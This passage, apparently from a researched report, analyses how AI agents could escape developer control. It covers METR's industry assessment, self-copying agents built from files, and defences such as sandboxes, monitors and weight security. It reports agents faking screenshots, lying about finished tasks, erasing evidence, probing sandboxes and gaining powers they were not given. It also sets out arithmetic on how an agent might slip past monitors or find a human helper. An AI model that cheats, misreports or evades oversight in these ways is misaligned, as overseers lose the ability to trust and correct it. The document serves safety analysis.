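But changing an opinion is very different from being willing to help an AI system escape control. Changing one's mind about a policy is legal and quick, and it carries little risk. Someone who hosted an unauthorised agent could lose their job or be prosecuted, and they would have to keep hosting it. Deception of the kind Demir faced is also different, because the agent only needed to make him doubt a fact, rather than change his values, and he could check the fact by running the code.

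An agent may need only one helper, so the average person's reaction is also the wrong measure. Suppose each person it approaches helps with probability *h*, reports it with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores it, and one report ends the attempt. The agent's chance of finding a helper before anyone reports it is then *h* / (*h* + *r*). If one person in a hundred would help and five in a hundred would report it, the agent succeeds about 17 per cent of the time. If only one in a thousand would report it, the agent succeeds about 91 per cent of the time, even though people are no more likely to help.

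Strangers' willingness to raise the alarm therefore matters as much as their resistance to persuasion, but the alarm also has to reach someone who can act on it. After Demir raised the alarm publicly, the agent kept arguing.

### People who have acted for a chatbot

Some people have already acted on a chatbot's behalf, knowing it was a chatbot. Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, told *Wired* in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had asked him to get it a lawyer, and that he had invited a lawyer to his home to talk to LaMDA. Lemoine believed LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him.

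TechCrunch reported in 2024 that the investor Marc Andreessen had given $50,000 in bitcoin that year to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, still ran the chatbot, so the gift did not make it any more independent of its operator.

Many people can become strongly attached to a chatbot without the chatbot having planned it. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez collected online posts by people who had grown close to a chatbot character and published texts on its behalf, some meant to bring the character back on another system. Public posts like these can't show how common the behaviour is, or how much of it was role play.

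None of these people removed a model from its developer's control. GPT-4o's admirers had to petition OpenAI because only OpenAI could decide to keep the model running. Someone equally attached to an open-weight model could keep a copy.

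## METR's assessment of unauthorised agents inside AI companies

An agent that stays inside the company that built it doesn't need someone to keep a copy of it, find a computer for it and pay for the electricity, as an agent running on an open-weight model does. The developer's data centres already hold the weights and the processors, and the developer pays the bills. A rogue deployment there could skip the stages of obtaining weights and earning money, but it would still have to get a share of the hardware.

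Both of those stages are difficult. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), two people at Anthropic or OpenAI must approve any access to model weights, so an agent could not copy them out on one employee's authority. Earning enough money to operate outside the company looks even harder. When testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access and told it to make as much money as possible, it made no money in any of four runs.

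An agent inside the company could also affect later models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples of severe risks that can arise before a model's release. The model might start a rogue deployment or try to corrupt its successor. An agent on a rented server would be outside the systems where the developer trains that successor.

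However, an agent that stays inside the company is much less independent than one that has left, because it lasts only until the developer finds it and shuts it down. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined how well agents could avoid detection and shutdown.

### Four companies over one month

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) proposed assessing each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and combining the results into a public report on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

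Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their full chains of thought. Each also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which non-public facts to disclose, and then wrote the public report.

Assessing whole companies makes sense because the same model could pose very different risks at two companies, depending on what each lets it do and how closely each watches it. Testing a model just before release is also late, because staff may already have been using it for months. 80,000 Hours points out that the transparency laws in California, New York and the European Union apply only once a company starts selling a model.

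METR assessed agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust. 80,000 Hours leaves out "plausibly" and says that models now have the means, motive and opportunity at all four companies. METR's wording is more reliable because METR based its conclusion on separate evidence for each of the three.

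### Strong engineering and poor judgement

By early 2026, agents were already doing a good deal of the companies' engineering. Google told METR that it used AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code", according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter calling for Congress to require outside assessments.

METR drew on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the results as very uneven. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. One benchmark, MirrorCode, asks an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents succeeded with programs that would take a person weeks to recreate.

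The agents were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. A METR researcher compiled 32 plans for getting past Anthropic's internal oversight, half of them effective and half not. Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling which were effective. When agents tried to act covertly, they made obvious mistakes, such as giving incoherent justifications. They could be just as inept at ordinary business. 80,000 Hours describes an Andon Labs experiment in which an AI running a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them for sale. Its scheduling mistakes also closed the shop for three days.

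METR's explanation is that agents do best when they can make many small attempts and learn quickly from each one. Programming allows this because an agent can run tests repeatedly as it works. An agent hiding from its developer gets little feedback until somebody catches it, and by then it may have no chance to use what it has learned. An agent's skill at programming is therefore weaker evidence of its skill at hiding than one might expect.

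### Cheating as evidence of motive

METR's evidence about motive comes mostly from agents that misbehaved while trying to finish a task. Secure AI Now counts 44 incidents in the report in which agents overstepped their assignments, deceived their operators or both. In one, an agent made a fake screenshot of a web application and presented it as proof that the work was done. Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes an OpenAI agent that ignored an instruction to use particular software and then erased the evidence of how it had reached its answer.

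The companies had published some of these incidents and told METR about others privately. The rest were cases of cheating in METR's own tests. The total therefore shows that such behaviour occurs, but not how often.

The cheating rates are more informative, though they measure different things. Secure AI Now reports that 16 per cent of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. METR treats its figure as a minimum and calls the runs "apparently-successful", because a run that cheats well looks like a success until someone checks it. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts. Companies usually report much lower rates, and 80,000 Hours attributes the gap to task difficulty, since agents cheat most on very hard or impossible tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task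 in 29 per cent of samples, up from 7 per cent for the previous model.

A cheating agent has a motive to start a rogue deployment if more computing power would help it finish its task. Agents usually work within a budget, and 80,000 Hours considers the need for more computing power the main reason a model in mid-2026 might start one. In one case, Opus 4.6 was instructed to use a particular older model, but the account for it had no credit left. Opus 4.6 noted that the scorer checked only the output, and it used a free model it had found online instead. A rogue deployment could begin similarly, if an agent ran out of processors before finishing its work.

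Cheating on a task is very different from wanting to be free of the company. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, which researchers construct to bring out bad behaviour. It gave those scenarios little weight. Secure AI Now argues that agents that cheat on a task would also undermine oversight to stay autonomous if they were capable of it. This seems only partly right, because the motive to cheat ends with the task, as it did for the OpenAI agents that tried to fool a scorer. The cheating rates are therefore better evidence of a motive for small, short-lived unauthorised deployments than for lasting ones.

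### Whether an attempt would succeed

Agents often had permissions comparable to human employees', according to Secure AI Now. METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of agents' actions. The companies' automated monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality. A METR researcher playing a hostile agent inside Anthropic got past its monitors with modest effort, but METR judged that current models would find this very hard because their written reasoning would expose them.

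That judgement depends on the models having to write their reasoning down. From information about how the models were built, METR concluded that each company's most capable model could not carry out long chains of reasoning any other way. It is less certain that people can always understand what the models write, and a monitor may misread it. In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) reports that a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. He replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in text that was not entirely English and that they could not fully understand.

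Imperfect monitoring can still catch an agent that has to take many actions. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that a deeply misaligned Claude acting against Anthropic would probably escape notice on any one occasion, but that the company would catch it within days, or weeks at most. Suppose a monitor has a one-in-twenty chance of catching each suspicious action, independently of the others. An agent that takes 20 such actions has a 36 per cent chance of escaping notice, and one that takes 100 has less than a 1 per cent chance. The agent's chances would be better if the monitor consistently missed one kind of action, because the agent could then repeat it with little added risk.

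### What it would take to be robust

METR assessed robustness by considering whether agents could hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, and whether they could keep one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. It judged that the agents of February and March could not have done either.

A larger deployment leaves more traces. A company with huge data centres might overlook the small foothold that 80,000 Hours describes, which would have enough computing power for about one copy of a leading model. To grow, an agent would have to take more hardware and coordinate more copies. Investigators could compare its activity with billing records, network logs and cloud service records, and a single inconsistency might expose it.

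Both tests assume that the company is already investigating, which OpenAI was not when its agents entered Hugging Face in July. A deployment that would fail either test could still last for some time if nobody became suspicious. This makes METR's conclusion less reassuring than it sounds, although an agent could not count on the company remaining inattentive.

Unless companies improved their alignment, security and monitoring, METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to rise substantially within months, mainly because of the pace of progress. Companies were also working hard to make agents better at forming and correcting long-range plans, a skill that customers want and a hidden agent would need. 80,000 Hours thinks agents will eventually become good at this, but does not know whether more of the same training will be enough.

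Later measurements support the first part of METR's reasoning. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have grown nearly fivefold between the end of the pilot and the report's publication on 20 November. But most of the tasks involve software, at which agents were already strong in March. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but they did not test whether agents could hide from an investigator. METR was probably right that robustness would rise, and its March findings should not be read as a limit on what agents can do now, although it is unknown how much better agents have become at staying hidden.

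### What the companies could withhold

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR regarded as an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could influence it in other ways. Before approving the release of its private information, any company could leave the pilot without METR telling the public. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this was subjective. It did not note the redaction of some interesting details that supported its main claims.

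METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it acknowledges that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to the main assessment. A commenter on METR's summary argued that evaluators need these relationships more than companies need the evaluations.

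METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. This may have made it easier for them to take part, but readers can't tell which company had the weakest safeguards or whether one was well ahead of the rest, both of which a regulator would want to know. The most detailed evidence about monitoring came from Anthropic alone. 80,000 Hours warns against concluding from this that Anthropic was unusually vulnerable, since it was the first to let an outsider look.

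These concessions are more likely to have hidden bad news than good news. They therefore give little reason to doubt the finding that agents could start small deployments, but more reason to doubt the finding that agents could not sustain them. However, much of the evidence that agents could not sustain deployments was about the models' poor judgement, which METR could test for itself. METR had to rely more on what the companies told it about permissions and monitoring, so those facts were harder to check.

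Ajeya Cotra, who led the report with Hjalmar Wijk, has since argued for publishing much more of the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, she says companies' safety claims are too vague for outsiders to verify or disprove. She wants assessors to publish enough for other scientists to reach their own conclusions, and for readers to see which assessors are competent and which are too friendly. She adds that competitors would benefit too, because they now learn about each other's safety work mainly from what is public. She accepts that companies will need to keep some information confidential.

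### The follow-up planned for late 2026

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. By early December it had not published a second industry-wide report, but it had reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the document and extensive other data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

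The three publications gave companies different powers over what METR could say.

| Publication | What METR could see | What a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and private information from four companies | Leave silently, or redact facts about itself |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
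| Automated research review, November 2026 | A private Risk Report and extensive other data from Anthropic | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the company's checks. Anthropic's power to veto publication still mattered, because readers would not have seen a review it blocked.

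METR has also gained closer access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements covering METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In its first assessment there, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a new test of its monitors.

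OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the company's pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms do not meet the pledge. Apollo Research, for example, can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

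A study of one training run could show why agents misbehave, but it would not show whether a hidden deployment could survive across a whole company. The new arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI also do not cover Google or Meta, the other two companies in the pilot.

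## Agents that run on downloadable or rented models

METR and the other assessors study agents running on the model developers' own machines. Anyone else can run an agent by downloading an open-weight model or paying for online access to a closed one. Either way, the agent would need to steal weights only if it depended on a particular closed model and had to keep using it after the developer cut off access.

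### An agent made mostly of files

In March 2026, the LessWrong user eggsyntax described this possibility in *Personality Self-Replicators*. The main example was OpenClaw, an open-source harness that had attracted intense interest since January. One OpenClaw agent is distinguished from another by a few text files of instructions and memory, which total about 50 kilobytes, or roughly 8,000 words. The rest of the harness is free to download, and the agent can use models from many suppliers. The weights of the largest Qwen model that copied itself in Palisade's tests take up more than two million times as much space as those text files.

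A personality self-replicator is an agent that copies these files to another computer and starts a second agent from them. eggsyntax thought current models could do this far more easily than they could take a closed model's weights. But the copy depends more on other people, who must keep supplying it with a model and a machine. eggsyntax later acknowledged that AISI had already included agents of this kind in RepliBench.

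The essay describes the likely harm as scams, spam and wasted computing power rather than a catastrophe, and compares it to the harm from computer viruses. But viruses can be very hard to get rid of. In 2021, police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop a malicious program called Emotet, but it was spreading again within a year.

Like Segerie, eggsyntax expects selection to favour copies that are good at surviving, because these agents can edit their own files and pass the changes on. But eggsyntax also told a commenter that many evolutionary lineages die out, and a population of agents might die out too if most changes made them worse at surviving.

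### The same agent on a different model

Whether an agent survives a change of model depends on what "the agent" means. One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* listed four possibilities: the weights, a character that emerges from training and instructions, a single conversation with its accumulated context, and the whole system of model, tools and memory. If the agent is its weights, switching models ends it and starts another. According to eggsyntax, the files matter most, so an agent that keeps its name, instructions and records continues on the new model.

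Another commenter objected that training fixes much of a model's character. Claude, for example, has a fairly limited range of characters whatever instructions it receives, and an agent that rents a model probably can't usefully retrain it. After switching models, the agent might still have its plans but be less able to carry them out, or the new model might read the plans and refuse to follow them.

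For someone trying to stop the agent, whether its activity continues seems to matter more than whether it is still the same agent. If the new model has the old one's passwords, money and list of unfinished tasks, the scam or intrusion can continue. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July, when agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind.

### A maintenance agent that retrained its model

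An agent can also keep its role and files while its underlying weights change. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes an example from controlled experiments by Irregular, a firm that tests the security of AI systems. Irregular built a system in which one copy of an open-weight model worked as a coding agent and another copy powered an application that translated plain-language requests into a query language the firm had invented. At first, the application got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly, but they did not mention training.

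The agent traced the errors to the shared model, trained it further and deployed the new version. Because both jobs used the same weights, future runs of the agent would use the new version too.

Irregular gave the agent the weights, training software and a way to replace the model. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had the weights and training software, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's own code. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they completed the whole update less reliably.

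The retraining is weak evidence that the agent wanted to escape or persist. No model could have seen the invented language before, so retraining was a sensible fix, and the agent changed itself only because the application used the same weights as the agent. It retrained the model in place and did not move to another machine or supplier.

The side effects are more worrying. Irregular showed that a model retrained in this way could absorb sensitive information and later repeat it without access to the source. In another demonstration, the retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. An operator could therefore lose a safeguard in every service that used the model, without anyone deciding to remove it. The firm recommends controls on whether an agent may change the model at all, and on how people test and approve the result.

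Irregular's record is a reason to read its account with some care. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026), the journalist Alexander Martin reports that the firm was behind tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real computer systems. Irregular blamed the test environment but would not tell him whether the same flaw had affected other clients. However, a poorly isolated test would not explain why an agent chose to retrain a model.

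### What people can still withdraw

How easily people could stop a file-based agent depends on where its model runs. The table compares three arrangements. In the last one, a backer (someone who willingly hosts the agent) runs everything at home.

| What the agent needs | Closed model from a paid service | Open-weight model on a rented machine | Open-weight model on a backer's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
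| Model | The developer can refuse service | Nobody can recall the weights | Nobody can recall the weights |
| Accounts | The model's supplier and other services can close them | The hosting company and other services can close them | Other services can close them |
| Payment | Stopping it cuts off the model and the hosting | Stopping it ends the hosting | The backer pays for electricity |
| Hosting | The host can stop the harness | The host can stop the harness and the model together | There is no hosting company |
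| Hardware | The developer or a cloud company owns it | A cloud company owns it | The backer owns it, and police could seize it |

As eggsyntax concludes, shutting down such an agent could be anything from simple to very difficult.

If a supplier refuses to serve the agent, the files remain, and another model can resume the work later. Suppose five companies sell a suitable model, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of recognising the agent and refusing it. An agent that tried them in turn would find a supplier about 41 per cent of the time. If the first company to refuse it warned the other four and they acted on the warning, the figure would fall to 10 per cent. Companies that don't share what they find are therefore much less likely to stop an agent than their individual detection rates suggest.

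### How far downloadable models trail

In March, eggsyntax thought this control was still strong because open-weight models were bad at long tasks, so an effective agent would need one of the best closed models, which only a few companies sold. How long that remains true depends partly on the gap between closed and open-weight models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on a general index, and counts the days since that closed model's release. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.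 Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

The gap looks longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 16 October, based its estimate on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, before Kimi's weights were available. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi now does about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the model that attacked a volunteer's software in the British test, in June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out. Epoch's estimate is therefore higher than Raschka's partly because it predates the release of Kimi's weights, though Kimi does not seem to close the difference completely.

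The estimated gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers can train their models to do well on questions they have seen. If so, the shorter estimates may understate how far open-weight models lag. An agent trying to support itself would also face many problems that no benchmark contains.

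The risk from open-weight models can grow even if they stay the same distance behind closed ones. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in cyber ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's December results suggest that the gap has since broadly held while both open and closed models have improved. An agent needs only enough ability to keep itself going, not as much as the best closed model has. Once closed models have enough, the gap is roughly how long it takes before anyone can download a model that does too.

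It could take longer before people can run such a model at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match leading models within a year.

### Forecasts from March 2026

Readers of *Personality Self-Replicators* disagreed about how soon such replicators would matter, partly because they were forecasting different events. One reader put the chance of them appearing by the end of 2026 at 50 per cent. Eggsyntax put the chance of them causing serious harm in 2026 below 20 per cent, not counting scams that people started. Both estimates could be right, because the first replicators might be too incompetent to do much damage. Eggsyntax added that the harm estimate had changed quickly over the previous month and would probably change again.

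Another commenter had expected OpenClaw-like agents to spiral out of control within weeks or months, but now thought this was probably wrong because the agents were not autonomous enough. The commenter still thought full autonomy might come soon, partly because of rumours that a new OpenAI model would have a much larger memory, but later edited the comment to say the rumours seemed exaggerated.

The most testable forecast came from a commenter who was running an OpenClaw agent for research. The agent was expensive and kept stopping to ask for permission. The commenter expected the danger to become serious once open-weight models were as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model the agent was using, and guessed that this would happen in six to nine months, between September and December.

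That forecast was about right on general capability. Kimi's weights came out eight months later, and by Raschka's measure Kimi matches a closed model from September, whereas Opus 4.6 dates from February. However, in October Sourbut still regarded full escape as hypothetical. A capable open-weight model makes an independent agent more feasible, but the agent still has to try to become independent, or someone has to make it try.

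### Agents set loose and agents that drift away

The same commenter thought that a deliberate attempt to make a leading closed model perpetuate itself by wrongdoing would fail because the model would refuse. Open-weight models offer much less protection of this kind. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published the paper, but AISI also warns that people can remove the safeguards of any model whose weights are public.

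When a person deliberately releases an agent, the agent's tendency to escape matters much less, because the person supplies the motive and perhaps also the money and computer. eggsyntax mentions an entrepreneur who said they wanted to create self-replicating agents and release them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tried to talk the entrepreneur out of it but failed.

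Other agents might leave a person's control without anyone intending it. An owner might write a careless instruction or stop paying attention while an agent keeps running. *Agents of Chaos* describes eleven case studies of poor control over agents, none of which required an agent to aim for independence. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, used resources without limit or got stuck in loops. One disabled its own email program in an attempt to keep something confidential.

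Eggsyntax argues that how an agent came to act outside human control mostly doesn't matter. That is reasonable for a hosting company, which has to shut the agent down either way, but the origin matters more to anyone trying to keep the agent from coming back. An owner who has lost track of an agent will often still hold its passwords and pay its bills, and will probably want it stopped. Someone who released one on purpose may have deliberately given up those controls, and can start another copy from the same files after each shutdown.

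## Securing model weights and watching agents inside the developer

A developer that keeps its best model's weights private can put several barriers between an agent and independence, though nobody can secure weights that anyone can download. An agent working inside the company meets these barriers in roughly this order: its training and its task, the sandbox where its commands run, the network around the sandbox, the monitors that watch it, the controls on who can read the weights, and a limit on how fast data can leave. Each barrier takes money or time, or makes work less convenient. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both strengthened their barriers after the incidents of July 2026.

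### Tasks an agent can finish or refuse

A breakout is easiest to prevent before an agent has a reason to attempt one. Some of OpenAI's tasks in July were impossible, and in some of AISI's runs a faulty prompt led agents to conclude, wrongly, that they could not succeed within the rules. AISI also describes a smaller case in which staff had accidentally made another cyber test unsolvable. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. This triggered a security alert but did no damage and leaked nothing.

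AISI now checks that its tasks are correctly specified and that an agent can solve them by the intended route. The surest check is to have someone solve the task first, but hard tasks take skilled people a long time. Requiring this check would also rule out some of the most informative tests, because finding the limit of a model's ability may require tasks that nobody has solved. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it difficult to ensure that every task in a very large run can be solved as intended.

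Faulty tasks can also reinforce unwanted behavior. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gained powers it was not supposed to have, and changed the time. The reward it received made similar searches more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

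In response, OpenAI is making wider use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, such as the go-ahead that one agent accepted from another in July.

An agent that has learned to give up on broken tasks may also give up on sound ones. If 5 per cent of tasks are broken and the agent gives up on all of them, but also on 5 per cent of the sound ones, about half of the tasks it abandons will be sound. Reducing agents' reasoning budgets has a similar drawback. OpenAI found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board, but it had set those budgets high to measure the most its models could do.

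Better tasks and training make an agent less likely to act outside its permitted bounds, but they do not limit the damage if it does. AISI says good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) also warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

### The sandbox and the network

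The next barriers are meant to stop an agent from breaking out. In July, the agents in OpenAI's tests had no direct internet access but could reach shared internal services that had it. The plan OpenAI published on 26 August therefore covers those services as well as the sandboxes.

Under the plan, high-risk code must run inside a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer and restricts access to the real one underneath. Two separate sets of network controls apply, one at the sandbox and one in the wider group of machines. Outgoing connections may go only to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk work has no direct or indirect internet connection and can get online material only from a service that stores copies of it. Further controls are meant to stop a program from changing its own network limits.

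In October, OpenAI went further. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing the company's most advanced models, and *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that those models will no longer have internet access during training.

AISI still allows internet access in some cyber tests, because human attackers have it and a test without it could understate what a model can do. But its staff must now justify that access instead of granting it by default, and AISI is adding finer controls on what agents can reach. Training runs can more easily do without internet access, because a developer can copy most of what they need in advance, while a realistic cyber test may need tools that nobody thought to copy. Allowing access makes AISI's measurements more accurate but puts outsiders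 at some risk, so AISI has more need to watch each test closely.

The Australian guidance also recommends giving agents few permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. An agent that escaped would then have less access and would lose it sooner. However, staff have to renew credentials during long jobs and deal with jobs that fail when credentials expire.

These changes have already delayed research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that some of the company's largest planned training runs were still on hold on 18 August. The incident was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

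Isolation can also worsen the problem of impossible tasks by leaving agents with more tasks they can't complete in the permitted way. OpenAI found that agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. An offline environment therefore has to include the tools and other resources that agents need for their tasks.

### Monitors and the people who answer them

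A sandbox can block an action without anyone learning that an agent tried it. Monitoring alerts the operator to such attempts so they can stop the run. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitoring can reveal mistakes, unapproved strategies and attempts at unauthorised actions, and can trigger automatic safeguards or human review.

OpenAI did not monitor the agents' chains of thought in the July tests. It now requires such monitoring in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra-class models, the rule also covers all other tool use. The monitors examine the agents' reasoning, their actions and the order of events for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage or attempts to bypass safeguards.

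Having a large model read everything would be very expensive, so the checks come in stages. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that small classifiers inspect the monitored model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more computing power.

Checking sessions in stages also reduces the number of false alarms that reach people. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of which involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless sessions would raise about 10,000 false alarms. If an automated investigator dismissed 99 per cent of them, staff would have about 100 to read as well as the real cases. A sensitive first check is practical only if the later checks are good at dismissing false alarms.

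Monitoring is of little use if staff don't act on alerts. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert about the message board and advised that the tests did not need to stop. Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

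The whole process should therefore take about an hour for the most serious alerts. The agents needed nearly 13 hours to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face, so a one-hour response would have been fast enough to interrupt them. However, staff will sometimes halt expensive work because of false alarms. OpenAI is also building tools to stop all evaluations of one type at once, and to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. It is setting clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

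In July, AISI had more trouble detecting the incident, which took three days, than responding to it. Its new monitoring runs live during each evaluation and can flag or block actions outside the task.

In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). Defences that work even when nobody can follow an agent's reasoning, including those that protect the model weights, therefore become more important.

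### Who can reach the weights

To run its own model elsewhere, an agent has to obtain the weights. Developers usually describe how well they protect weights using terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from RAND, an American research organisation. The report defines five security levels according to the kind of attacker a developer could probably keep out.

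| Security level | Attackers the developer should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level attackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state-level attackers |

The report distinguishes 38 kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the report. A level therefore describes a whole set of defences, and a developer can't reach it by installing one product.

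Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had adopted its ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The policy behind the standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against such attackers. The standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insider risk, but not sophisticated insiders or those working for a state. This is close to RAND's third level, though the two schemes draw their boundaries differently. OpenAI's August report lists security measures but doesn't claim a RAND level.

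Outsiders can't easily check such claims. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* concludes from the policy's list of attackers that the company probably falls short. Anthropic wrote in its report on the safeguards that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". Protection against the strongest states is further off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a standard for RAND's top security level, appeared only in 2026.

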